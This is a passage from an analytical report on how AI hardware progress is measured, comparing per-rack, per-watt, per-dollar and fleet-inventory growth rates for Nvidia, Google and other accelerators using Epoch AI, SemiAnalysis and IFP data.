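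Nvidia recommends the four-server layout but tells customers to adjust it to the maximum power their building can supply to each rack. An older data centre might therefore put fewer servers in each rack and spread them over more floor space. The servers would compute just as fast, but the rate per rack would fall.

The rate can also rise when more servers are put in each rack. The Rubin version of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts eight servers in a rack instead of four. The number of chips per rack doubles to 64 and the power quadruples to about 225 kW, but each scale-up domain, the group of chips that can work closely together, still has only eight. A series based on racks would still count this as progress in aggregation.

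The number in a rack's product name can refer to dies or packages. Nvidia first announced its Vera Rubin rack as the NVL144, for its 144 compute dies, and now sells it as the NVL72, for its 72 packages. *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*, an article on the technology site TweakTown, used the earlier name and described each Rubin chip as having two dies of nearly the maximum size. Multiplying 144 by the 50 petaFLOP/s that Nvidia lists per package would give twice the rack's sparse 4-bit rate.

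The NVL576, a later rack in the same plans, is named for its die count. Andy Sun's unofficial comparison of Nvidia systems lists its peak rate as 5 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits and its power as 600 kW. On those figures, it would have 14 times the peak rate of a GB300 rack but only 3.1 times the peak rate per watt.

Comparisons between companies are even less stable. Liang lists 4,614 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits for Google's Ironwood chip, so a 64-chip Google rack has a peak rate about 18% below a GB300 rack's. The full pod peaks at 42.5 exaFLOP/s, equal to 118 GB300 racks.

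### Which watts to count

Dividing by power avoids most of these problems because power grows with the amount of hardware. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* calls performance per watt "a metric that can't be gamed", but it is referring to the output of running systems. Performance per watt calculated from peak rates and rated power depends on which equipment the power rating covers and how fast the chips run.

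The usual power rating for a chip is its thermal design power (TDP), the heat its cooling system must be able to remove. Epoch AI used TDP in its 2023 study but warned against relying on it for exact comparisons. Chips can briefly exceed their TDP but draw less on average, and companies allow different safety margins in setting it.

Power ratings vary even for a single rack design. The 72 AI chips in a GB200 NVL72 have a combined TDP of 86 kW. Nvidia rates the whole rack at 120 kW, which also covers the ordinary processors, switches and other equipment. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* data sheet gives an operating power of 125 to 135 kW for the same design. In another version of *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, Nvidia budgets 1.2 MW for a unit of eight racks and their supporting equipment, or 150 kW per rack. The dense 8-bit rate per watt therefore falls from 4.2 teraFLOP/s for the chips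 alone to 3.0 for the rack at Nvidia's rating and 2.4 for the eight-rack unit.

Adding up the power supplies' capacity would give a worse answer, because half of it is there in case the other half fails. Each GB200 rack has eight 33 kW power shelves, for a total of 264 kW.

The boundary could extend to the whole building, to include cooling and power conversion. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page includes an estimate that AI chips use about 40% of the power in AI data centres. Rack ratings leave out much of the remaining 60%.

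A chip also usually performs more operations per watt when it runs more slowly, because power rises faster than clock speed. Nvidia's H100 data sheet gives a configurable TDP of "up to" 700 watts. The B100 and the GB200 chip, which both have two Blackwell dies, show the effect of operating speed. Liang lists the B100 at a dense 8-bit rate of 3.5 petaFLOP/s and 5.0 teraFLOP/s per watt, which implies a rating of 700 watts. The GB200 chip reaches 5 petaFLOP/s at the 1,200 watts that SemiAnalysis lists for it, or 4.2 teraFLOP/s per watt. The B100's peak rate is 30% lower than the GB200 chip's, and its power rating is 42% lower.

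Among Blackwell chips, the B100 is 1.8 times as efficient as the H100, the GB200 chip is 1.5 times as efficient, and the GB300 chip is 1.3 times as efficient. A forecaster who always picks the fastest version of each generation will find slower growth in efficiency than one who picks the most efficient version.

Operators can make a similar choice for an entire site. Nvidia says its MaxLPS hardware and software tools can fit up to 40% more chips within the same site power. Its estimate that 100 megawatts can support 40,000 Rubin chips assumes these tools. That works out to 2.5 kW of site power per chip, or 180 kW for 72 chips. Without the tools, the same site might hold about 29,000 chips at 3.5 kW each. The reference rack of Rubin servers also works out to 3.5 kW per chip, or about 250 kW for 72 chips, which is the upper end of the range in the table.

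Neither end of that range is a rating for the Vera Rubin NVL72. The lower figure includes cooling for the building, so the rack itself could be more efficient than the table indicates. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* page, an unofficial source, lists a TDP of about 1.8 kW for the chip in a power-saving mode and 2.3 kW in a faster one. At those ratings, the 72 chips alone would draw 130 to 166 kW, which is compatible with a rack total of 180 to 250 kW.

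### The step from the H100 to the GB300

Nvidia sold the H100 in servers, so comparing the two generations by rack requires an assumption about how many servers a rack holds. The comparison here uses four DGX H100 servers per rack, as in Nvidia's reference design for the similar B300 servers. Such a rack has 32 chips, a dense 8-bit rate of 63.3 petaFLOP/s and a rated power of 40.8 kW. The annual rates below assume three years between the two products.

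| Dense 8-bit rate per | H100 | GB300 | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scale-up domain | 15.8 petaFLOP/s | 360 petaFLOP/s | 22.7 | 183% |
| rack | 63.3 petaFLOP/s | 360 petaFLOP/s | 5.7 | 78% |
| rated watt, chip only | 2.83 teraFLOP/s | 3.57 teraFLOP/s | 1.26 | 8% |
| rated watt, whole server or rack | 1.55 teraFLOP/s | 2.67 teraFLOP/s | 1.7 | 20% |

The peak rate of the scale-up domain rises by a factor of 22.7 because it has 18 times as many dies, each with a peak rate 1.26 times as high. The rack has 2.25 times as many chips, and the rate per chip is 2.53 times as high. About 31% of the growth per rack, measured on a logarithmic scale, remains after dividing by rack power.

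The assumption about servers affects only the rack row. With one H100 server per rack, the rack ratio would be 22.7, the same as for the scale-up domain. With eight servers, as in the Rubin design, it would be 2.8. The ratio per rack watt would still be 1.7, because adding H100 servers increases the power as well as the peak rate.

Efficiency improved more for the whole machine than for the chips inside it. In the DGX H100, eight chips at 700 watts account for 5.6 kW of the 10.2 kW total, or 55%. (Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, a carbon footprint document, also gives 5.6 kW as the typical power of the board that carries the eight chips.) In the GB300 rack, 72 chips at 1,400 watts account for about 101 kW of 135 kW, or 75%. The larger share contributes a factor of 1.36, which combines with the chip's own gain:

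1.26 × 1.36 ≈ 1.7.

More than half of the improvement per rack watt, on a logarithmic scale, therefore came from using less power for everything other than the AI chips. Some of this may be a change in what the ratings cover. The DGX H100's 10.2 kW includes the fans inside the server, whereas the GB300 rack is liquid-cooled and its 135 kW may not include pumps outside the rack. The saving also can't continue for long, because efficiency would rise by only another third even if the chips took all of the rack's power.

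The gain also depends on which power rating is used. The DGX H100's 10.2 kW is a maximum, while Lenovo's 135 kW for the GB300 rack is a thermal design figure, with peaks of up to 155 kW. Using the peak lowers the GB300 rack to 2.32 teraFLOP/s per watt and the gain to a factor of 1.5, or 14% a year. SemiAnalysis counts 2.12 kW per GB300 chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, which gives 153 kW for 72 chips, close to the peak. The factor of 1.7 is therefore the high end of a range that starts at 1.5.

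### Epoch AI's trend for single chips

The best-known estimate of growth in efficiency is much higher than 8% a year. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's energy page still gave the 40% rate in late 2026.

Epoch AI's 2023 study found slower growth. Across 43 accelerators, the peak rate per watt of TDP doubled every 3.0 years, or 26% a year. The middle 90% of its bootstrap estimates ran from 2.7 to 3.3 years, or 29% to 23% a year, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference from 40%.

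Much of the difference probably comes from the number format. The 2023 estimate uses 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary processing units for every chip, so it leaves out the benefit of tensor cores. Rahman's examples use 16-bit tensor rates, which reach 1.4 teraFLOP/s per watt for the H100 and 2.1 for MTIA, Meta's in-house accelerator.

Liang's survey finds that efficiency for 16-bit arithmetic improved roughly 100-fold, or 43% a year, from Nvidia's K20X in 2012, which had no tensor cores, to the GB300 in 2025. Growth of 26% a year over the same 13 years would give only a 20-fold improvement. The move to 16-bit tensor cores could explain all of the remaining factor of five, since the 2023 study found that it made chips about eight times as fast on average. A steady 26% trend combined with a single change of format can therefore look like growth of 40% a year.

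The choice of chips may also contribute. Rahman followed leading hardware, while the 2023 study fitted a line through all the accelerators in its dataset. Specialised chips such as MTIA can raise the leading edge without changing the average much. The 2023 study also gave a doubling time of 2.7 years for ordinary graphics processors, which may be the source of the 2.7-year figure in Epoch AI's overview of AI chips. The overview pairs that figure with growth of 40%, which is inconsistent with it.

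Whole machines improved their operations per watt by about 40% a year for some time, even with the number format held constant. Nvidia's systems did so from the DGX-2 to the GB200 rack. Figures from Jouppi and colleagues imply that Google's pods did too, with a 15-fold gain in 16-bit operations per watt over eight years. These gains include power savings in the equipment around the chips, so the chips alone may not have improved that fast.

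Recent chips have fallen behind a trend of 40% growth a year in performance per watt. At that rate, 16-bit performance would have risen from the H100's 1.4 teraFLOP/s per watt to about 3.9 by 2025, but the GB300 reaches 1.8, Ironwood about 2.4 and the B100 2.5. If Rubin's TDP is 2.3 kW, growth from the H100 to Rubin will have been about 5% a year at 16 bits and 28% at 8 bits. Growth from the H100 to Nvidia's newest chips exceeds 40% a year only when the H100 is measured at 8 bits and the newer chips at 4 bits, which gives 56% a year for the GB300 and about 52% for Rubin.

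## Prices and sales: trends per dollar

Performance per dollar is a product's peak rate divided by its price, so an added die counts against the product only to the extent that it raises the price buyers pay. Epoch AI finds that AI chips improve by 49% a year on this measure. By its figures, a dollar buys 2.33 times as much computing power on a GB300 as on an H100. The ratio falls to about 1.55 when both chips use 8-bit numbers.

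### One price for each product

The older kind of price series gives each product one price and one point on the graph. Epoch AI's 2022 study did this for 470 graphics processors that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It found that performance per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72 years), or grew 33% a year.

Performance per chip doubled every 2.31 years in the same data, nearly the same rate as performance per dollar, so the typical price rose by only about 2% a year. Forecasters can no longer treat the two units as interchangeable, because a GB300 chip costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100.

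The result depended somewhat on which products the study included. For 26 processors that machine learning researchers had used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. The study's tentative explanation was that laboratories had simply started to buy better products, and the interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years was too wide to show a real difference. For the processors with the best ratio in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. Earlier estimates for graphics processors ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

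The 2022 study concluded that a doubling time below two years was implausible. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 1.7 years, but it measures something different. The older series used 32-bit arithmetic and weighted all chips equally, regardless of how many were sold.

### Weighting chips by spending

The 2026 series starts from sales. For each quarter Q, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q) / Σ priceᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q),

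where i runs over 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. The numerator is the total computing power sold, measured by TPP (peak rate times bit width), and the denominator is the total spent. This is the same as averaging each chip's own ratio, weighted by its share of spending. In the last quarter of 2025, the GB300 took 53% of the $60 billion in the data and Google's TPU v6e took 3%, so the GB300 counted for far more, although the TPU had a much better ratio.

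Nvidia doesn't publish its sales by chip. In its methodology for chip sales, Epoch AI uses comments from earnings calls to divide the company's quarterly revenue among its chips, then divides each chip's revenue by an estimated price to get the number sold. Most chips keep one price throughout. The exception is the H100, grouped with the H200 (a version with more memory), whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Using consumer price data to convert all spending to 2025 dollars raises the growth rate from 45% to 49% a year.

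Epoch AI estimated the 49% by fitting an exponential curve to 12 quarters of data, from early 2023 to the end of 2025. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% in November 2026.

Growth was far from steady. The averages below follow from Epoch AI's published table of ratios and spending:

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | GB200 and GB300 share of spending |
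|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI estimates that the average grew by 6% a year up to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Most had moved by the last quarter of 2025, when the average rose by only 2%. The 49% therefore covers a period with one change of generation, and a series that started or stopped a year earlier would give a much lower rate.

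Another jump in performance per dollar has probably begun. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports the first large sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, in a quarter when the company's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion. A Rubin chip performs 8-bit operations at 3.5 times the GB300's rate, so performance per dollar will rise unless the price has gone up as much.

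### The step from the H100 to the GB300

Epoch AI's table gives the H100 a score of 1.00 at its 2025 price, the GB200 1.76 and the GB300 2.33. The GB300's score is consistent with Epoch AI's price estimate only if it uses the chip's 4-bit rate. At 4 bits the GB300's TPP is 60,000, or 3.79 times the H100's, so a score of 2.33 implies a price 1.63 times as high, or about $42,300, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range of $38,000 to $49,000. At 8 bits its TPP is 40,000, and the same score would imply a price of about $28,200, well below that range.

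IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from a US think tank, lists the same dense 8-bit rates as Nvidia's specifications, a 2.53-fold increase per chip. On those figures, the gain per dollar is

2.53 / 1.63 ≈ 1.55.

The GB200's score stays at 1.76 because its 4-bit rate is exactly twice its 8-bit rate. At 8 bits, a dollar bought 12% less arithmetic in a GB300 than in a GB200. GB300 buyers were paying for extra memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

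The 2.33 figure is better than 1.55 only for work that runs almost entirely in 4-bit arithmetic. In late 2025, industry experts told IFP that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train models. IFP also notes that Hopper chips can store a model's weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which gives them much of the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic when generating text.

The number format also affects the whole trend. Refitting Epoch AI's table with the GB300 at its 8-bit rate and every other chip unchanged lowers the estimated growth from 49% to about 40% a year.

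The prices are less certain than the specifications. For Hopper, the best evidence is from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed sales of four million chips for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The GB300's price is more of a guess, since Epoch AI estimated it by adding 10% to 20% to its price range for the GB200. Depending on which ends of Epoch AI's price ranges for the H100 and the GB300 are used, the gain per dollar is between 1.1 and 2.0 times.

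Huang's figures also allow a check on the Blackwell prices. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Huang said six million, but he was counting dies, so his figure is equivalent to three million chips. If overestimated prices explained the whole gap, the gain would be about 1.8 times instead of 1.55. Epoch AI suggests other possible causes, such as sales of cheaper Blackwell versions or errors in dividing revenue between generations.

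Over three years, a 1.55-fold gain is 16% a year and a 2.33-fold gain is 33% a year. Both gains compare the two chips at 2025 prices, as a buyer would have that year. The H100 cost more in early 2023, about $32,500 in 2025 dollars. Measured from that price, the 8-bit gain rises from 1.55-fold to 1.94-fold, or 25% a year, because it includes the fall in the H100's price.

A GB300 costs about $21,000 per die, including memory and packaging, compared with $26,000 for the single-die H100. On a logarithmic scale, the lower price per die accounts for nearly half of the 1.55-fold gain in performance per dollar, and faster dies account for the rest.

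### Whose dollar counts

Epoch AI prices each chip at its cost to the chip's main owner. Nvidia sells mostly to other companies, so the price of its chips includes its profit margin. Google and Amazon build chips mostly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners.

A gross margin m turns a production cost into a price:

price = production cost / (1 − m).

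A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin, and the same chip sells for $4,000 at a 75% margin. Epoch AI puts the margin of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, at around 60%. Nvidia's gross margin for the whole company was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

This helps explain why the TPU v6e scores 5.88. Broadcom makes one for $1,600 to $1,900, and Google pays about $4,100. At a 75% margin, the price would be about $7,000 and the score 3.4. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's peak rate but scores 4.38 because Amazon gets it for about $4,000.

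Dividing TPP by production cost instead of purchase price excludes the companies' profit margins. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, the GB200 chip sold separately, costs about $6,400 to make. Using the GB200's peak rate, the B200 has a TPP of 6.3 per dollar of production cost, compared with 8.4 for the TPU v6e. The TPU's lead is therefore about 1.3 times, or 1.1 to 1.7 times across the cost ranges. At purchase prices it is 3.3 times, so margins explain most of that lead.

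Because the series mixes these two kinds of price, it can rise or fall even when the chips don't change. If buyers in late 2025 had moved a tenth of all spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, the average would have risen by 15%. Google and Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, but Epoch AI's data don't yet include those sales. If outside buyers pay a higher price, including their purchases would lower the average.

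Export rules also affect the average. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China with much slower arithmetic to meet US limits, scores only 0.32 and accounted for 11% of spending in early 2025. Without it, the average for that quarter would have been 9% higher. After the US government halted those sales in April 2025, the H20 soon dropped out of the series.

### Cards, whole machines and rent

Epoch AI uses the price of the chip on its card or module, but many buyers pay for complete machines, and others rent. These are prices per chip, with the gain in dense 8-bit performance per dollar:

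| Price | Hopper | Blackwell Ultra | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card or module, 2025 | $26,000 | $42,300 | 1.55 |
| Complete machine, very large buyer | $23,700 | $41,700 | 1.44 |
| Complete machine, smaller buyer | $35,000 | $53,500 | 1.65 |
| New eight-chip server, asking price | $40,600 | $68,000 | 1.36 |
| Refurbished H100 server against a new B300 server | $30,800 | $68,000 | 1.03 |
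| Rented eight-chip server, per hour | $2.82 | $5.16 | 1.23 |

The figures for complete machines are estimates and reports that Epoch AI collected. For the very large buyer, the table uses SemiAnalysis' estimate for an H100 server and the bank HSBC's estimate of $3 million for a GB300 rack. For smaller buyers, it uses public H100 listings and the $3.7 million to $4 million that Apple reportedly paid per GB300 rack. The card price of an H100 is higher than the very large buyer's price for a complete server, but Epoch AI had raised the card price to allow for the more expensive H200 and for some sales of whole servers.

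The asking prices are median advertised prices from Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index*, and actual sale prices may be lower. Advertised prices for a B300 server ran from $400,000 to $682,000. A refurbished H100 server offered almost as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as a new B300, because the price of used hardware adjusts to what newer hardware can do.

In 2025, IFP collected rental prices for the H200 and the B300. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip generates text, and the H200 server provided about 10% more of it per rental dollar than the B300.

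### Adding the network and the electricity

IFP's data also show what happens when the dollar covers more of the equipment. It assumes that servers account for 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, the network between them for 19% and energy for 10%. Matching the B300 cluster's peak 8-bit rate takes 2.25 times as many H200 servers. IFP takes relative rental prices as a guide to relative server costs, and assumes that network costs rise roughly in line with the number of chips. The cost of an H200 cluster relative to a B300 cluster is then

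0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45.

The B300's advantage therefore grows from 1.23 times for servers alone to 1.45 times for the cluster, mainly because an H200 cluster needs more than twice as many network connections for the same arithmetic. Card prices miss this saving. (IFP rounds the extra cost to 50%.)

Total cost of ownership also depends heavily on the assumed life of the hardware. A $42,300 chip costs $1.21 an hour over four years and $0.80 over six, before power and other expenses. The assumed life doesn't affect the ratio between two generations if it is the same for both, but an owner who expects to retire the older chip sooner should assign it a higher hourly cost.

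### Rents during a shortage

In early 2026, rents rose sharply for hardware that hadn't changed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The rent rose 38% in five months, so a dollar rented 28% less computing. Before late 2025, most of the market had expected H100 rents to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

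The index comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, which SemiAnalysis checks against actual transactions. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself, which gives it good access to prices but also a business interest in the market.

Other rental prices show that the shortage continued, although measures of the price level differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised H100 rent of $3.53 an hour in the same week of October 2026, 29% above the transaction price. SemiAnalysis notes that providers often leave advertised prices unchanged for long periods. Rents also rose less on longer contracts. TMTPost's Chinese news brief *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites data from the firm Silicon Data showing that B200 rents rose 28% for immediate use, 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts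 between May and November 2026.

Purchase prices also rose. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in the cost of memory and other components. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped new projects, which tightened supply and pushed rents up further. Epoch AI's purchase series doesn't show these changes because it ends in 2025, just as rents began to climb, and holds each Blackwell chip's price constant across quarters. Extending it without updating those prices would show steady or rising performance per dollar in a year when many buyers were getting less.

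A shortage can make owning chips look cheaper. SemiAnalysis points out that higher rents keep old chips profitable for longer. This longer working life lowers the hourly cost of owning them, so a rent index could rise while an estimate of ownership costs falls.

The ratio between different chips' rents has been steadier than the rents themselves. The B300 cost 16% more to rent than the B200 in IFP's 2025 data, and 14% more in November 2026 according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It is therefore easier to use dollars to compare two chips on sale at the same time than to measure change from one year to the next.

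### How much of the trend is technology

The main argument for using the dollar is that it includes the cost of the added hardware that inflates other measures. The peak rate of a scale-up domain rose 22.7-fold from the H100 to the GB300, but performance per dollar rose only 1.55-fold. A card price covers only part of that hardware, so including links, switches and coolers requires a system price or a calculation like IFP's.

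However, the market effects mixed into prices are at least as large as the gain from one generation. Raising gross margin from 60% to 75% raises the price by a factor of 1.6, which would cancel a 1.55-fold gain. H100 rental prices rose by 38% within five months. It is hard to tell from prices alone whether one generation's change reflects better engineering or a shift in bargaining power.

Over longer periods, improvements in the technology affect performance per dollar more than price changes do. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, with roughly 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price in constant dollars. Cost-effectiveness therefore grew 49% a year, although this includes one-off gains from tensor cores and smaller number formats. An unobserved 1.6-fold change in price would move that rate only to about 42% or 57%, depending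 on the direction of the change.

Errors in the hardware trend carry over into estimates that use it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate progress in algorithms, they divided the trend for models that anyone can download and run by Rahman's estimate of falling hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3. Assuming an annual hardware gain of 49% instead of 40% would change such a result by only 6%. But if hardware rents rose by 38% in a year when the trend assumed a 40% gain, the same calculation would understate progress in algorithms by a factor of 1.9.

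## Inventories of clusters, data centres and chip fleets

Specification sheets and prices describe one product at a time. An inventory also counts how much hardware exists, so it can separate growth in the number of units from growth in computing power per unit. In the largest public inventory of AI supercomputers, the performance of leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year. The two factors multiply to nearly the same total whichever unit is used, but growth in computing power per unit accounts for half of the total if the unit is a chip and less than a third if it is a watt or a dollar.

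### How to find 500 supercomputers

The Top500, the usual list of supercomputers, is a poor guide to AI hardware because owners choose whether to take part and the ranking uses a test in 64-bit arithmetic. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores on that test, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built their own list of systems. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 12 days at a time from January 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted names and chip counts from over 20,000 websites, producing about 2,500 candidates, and people checked the results. A system qualified if its AI chips were on one campus and if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. The list has 501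 systems from 2019 onwards. The paper calculates growth rates from the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating.

Pilz and colleagues estimate they found 10–20% of the capacity that met their definition. Coverage is uneven because Nvidia's customers often publicise their clusters, while Google has little reason to describe its own. The data include 20–37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and 43% of Meta's chips but none of Apple's.

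A change in coverage can look like growth. The list covered 10% of China's total 16-bit capacity in 2023 and 20% in 2024, based on estimates of that total by the market research firm IDC. From 2023 to 2024, the list's Chinese total grew 3.5-fold, while IDC's estimate grew only 1.7-fold. Growth rates for the top ten systems are more reliable because record-breaking clusters are harder to hide than small ones, but a few missing large systems would still change those rates.

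### One total, split three ways

At 16 bits, the peak rate of leading systems grew 2.54-fold a year (90% interval 2.35 to 2.74). These are the annual growth factors behind it, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Unit | Growth in quantity | Growth in performance per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1.60 (1.45–1.78) | 1.60 (1.49–1.71) | 2.56 |
| Watt of facility power | 1.95 (1.77–2.15) | 1.34 (1.25–1.43) | 2.61 |
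| Dollar of hardware cost | 1.92 (1.76–2.11) | 1.36 (1.29–1.42) | 2.61 |

The products have to agree because performance equals chips times performance per chip, and also watts times performance per watt. The small gaps probably come from rounding and from systems that lack a cost or power figure. The three rows split the same total in different ways, so their agreement is not extra evidence that the total is right.

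On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for 50% of the growth, better efficiency for 30% and better value for 32%. The chip share is higher because each chip also came to use more power and cost more. Dividing the quantity columns shows that power per chip rose about 22% a year and cost per chip about 20%. Because those rates are so close, watts per dollar of hardware stayed roughly constant, which Epoch AI also finds for chips.

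Pairing a quantity with the wrong rate gives a very different forecast. Multiplying annual growth in power (1.95-fold) by annual growth in performance per chip (1.60-fold) counts the rise in power per chip twice. The result is 3.12-fold growth a year, or 296-fold over five years, compared with 106-fold at the measured rate. Multiplying growth in chips by growth in performance per watt omits that rise and gives only 45-fold over five years.

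The split also depends on which systems and number formats are counted. Among company-owned systems, performance grew 2.69-fold a year, and 60% of that growth came from adding chips. Using each system's fastest rate at 32, 16 or 8 bits leaves total growth almost unchanged at 2.55-fold, but raises growth in performance per chip to 1.77-fold.

Growth of 60% a year per chip is well above Rahman's 36%, probably because leading systems use the newest chips. Little of this growth came from putting more dies in a package. Nvidia's V100 provided most of the capacity in 2019, and its H100 and H200 did by 2025. All three have one die. The data end just too early for large sites using Blackwell, which has two dies per chip, to affect the trend.

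The watt and dollar rows depend heavily on assumptions. Owners reported power for only 15% of the systems. For the others, Pilz and colleagues calculated

facility power = rated chip power × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE,

where 2.03 allows for the rest of the server and the network. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is facility power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. For cost, they usually multiplied the chips' price by 1.64 for servers, 1.23 for the network and 0.85 for a bulk discount, or about 1.71 in total.

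Because a constant multiplier changes the level of a series but not its growth, the cost and efficiency trends are close to chip trends with a fixed overhead. Only PUE changes, from an assumed 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, which adds less than 2% a year to efficiency. A saving inside the rack, like the one between the H100 server and the GB300 rack, would not show up in these trends. Epoch AI has since lowered the 2.03 multiplier to 1.82 in its cluster database, which cuts estimated power by 10% without changing its growth.

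### Sales, stock and records

Counting chips from sales data avoids having to find every site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's dense 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplying by the number sold, so each GB300 chip counts as 2.53. The H20 counts as only 0.15, although its fast memory lets it match the H100 on some inference tasks.

Several growth rates in these units are easy to confuse:

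| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Flow: computing power sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Flow: computing power sold each quarter | since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Stock: all computing power sold so far | year to September 2025 | 3.3-fold |
| Record: most computing power at one site | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| Record: most IT power at one site | since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold |

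Three of these figures are 3.3 by coincidence. Epoch AI presents the second row as growth in total available capacity (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), but fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The second row is higher than the first because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew at an annualised rate of roughly sixfold as the H100 arrived.

The central estimates in Epoch AI's sales table add up to a total stock of 5.0 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2024 and 16.5 million a year later, a 3.3-fold increase. Actual growth was probably slightly slower, because the table leaves out chips from before 2022 and some smaller makers' chips from before 2024. Epoch AI separately estimates that the stock tripled during 2025.

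The stock of chips and annual sales grow at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for a long time. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales for a while because there are so few older chips. If annual sales had grown 2.5-fold again, the stock would have grown about 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026.

A record covers only the largest site, and the choice of unit can change which site that is. In November 2026, the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon owns and the AI developer Anthropic uses, had the most IT power (power capacity for computing equipment), at about 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by the AI company SpaceXAI, second at about 946 megawatts. But Colossus 2 had the most computing power, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

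The computing record doubles every seven months and the power record every ten months. Dividing the first annual growth factor by the second implies that computing power per watt rises 43% a year, faster than the 34% in the supercomputer study. This is weak evidence that efficiency is improving faster than before, because the newer figure uses 8-bit rates and its computing and power records may come from different sites.

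### Nvidia's sales in four units

Nvidia sold slightly fewer AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but 2.85 times as much computing power. The following figures come from Epoch AI's sales estimates, with one die for each Hopper chip and two for each Blackwell chip:

| Unit | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth in quantity | Growth in computing power per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97 | 2.94 |
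| Dies | 1.07 million | 1.92 million | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| Rated chip power | 664 MW | 1,270 MW | 1.91 | 1.49 |
| Spending on chips | $23.1 billion | $39.5 billion | 1.71 | 1.67 |

Measured by chip count, all of the growth came from better technology, whereas by any of the other units more than half came from buying more silicon, power or hardware. Part of the gain per die also came from a change in product mix rather than engineering, since the H20 made up one in four of Nvidia's chips in the first quarter shown and almost none in the second. Excluding the H20 lowers the gain per die to 1.25, about the same as on the specification sheets.

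The chip count tracks computing power more closely when no new generation is taking over. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number of Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, so average computing power per chip rose only about 21%.

### From the chip to the whole site

Using a whole site as the unit includes cooling, networks and buildings in the totals. For large data centres, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment in satellite images and checks permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with 44%. The total across tracked sites rises partly because Epoch AI tracks more of them.

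New Carlisle is one of the few sites with all three published figures. In spring 2026, it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion in capital costs. The 1.1 gigawatts appears to be facility power, which gives

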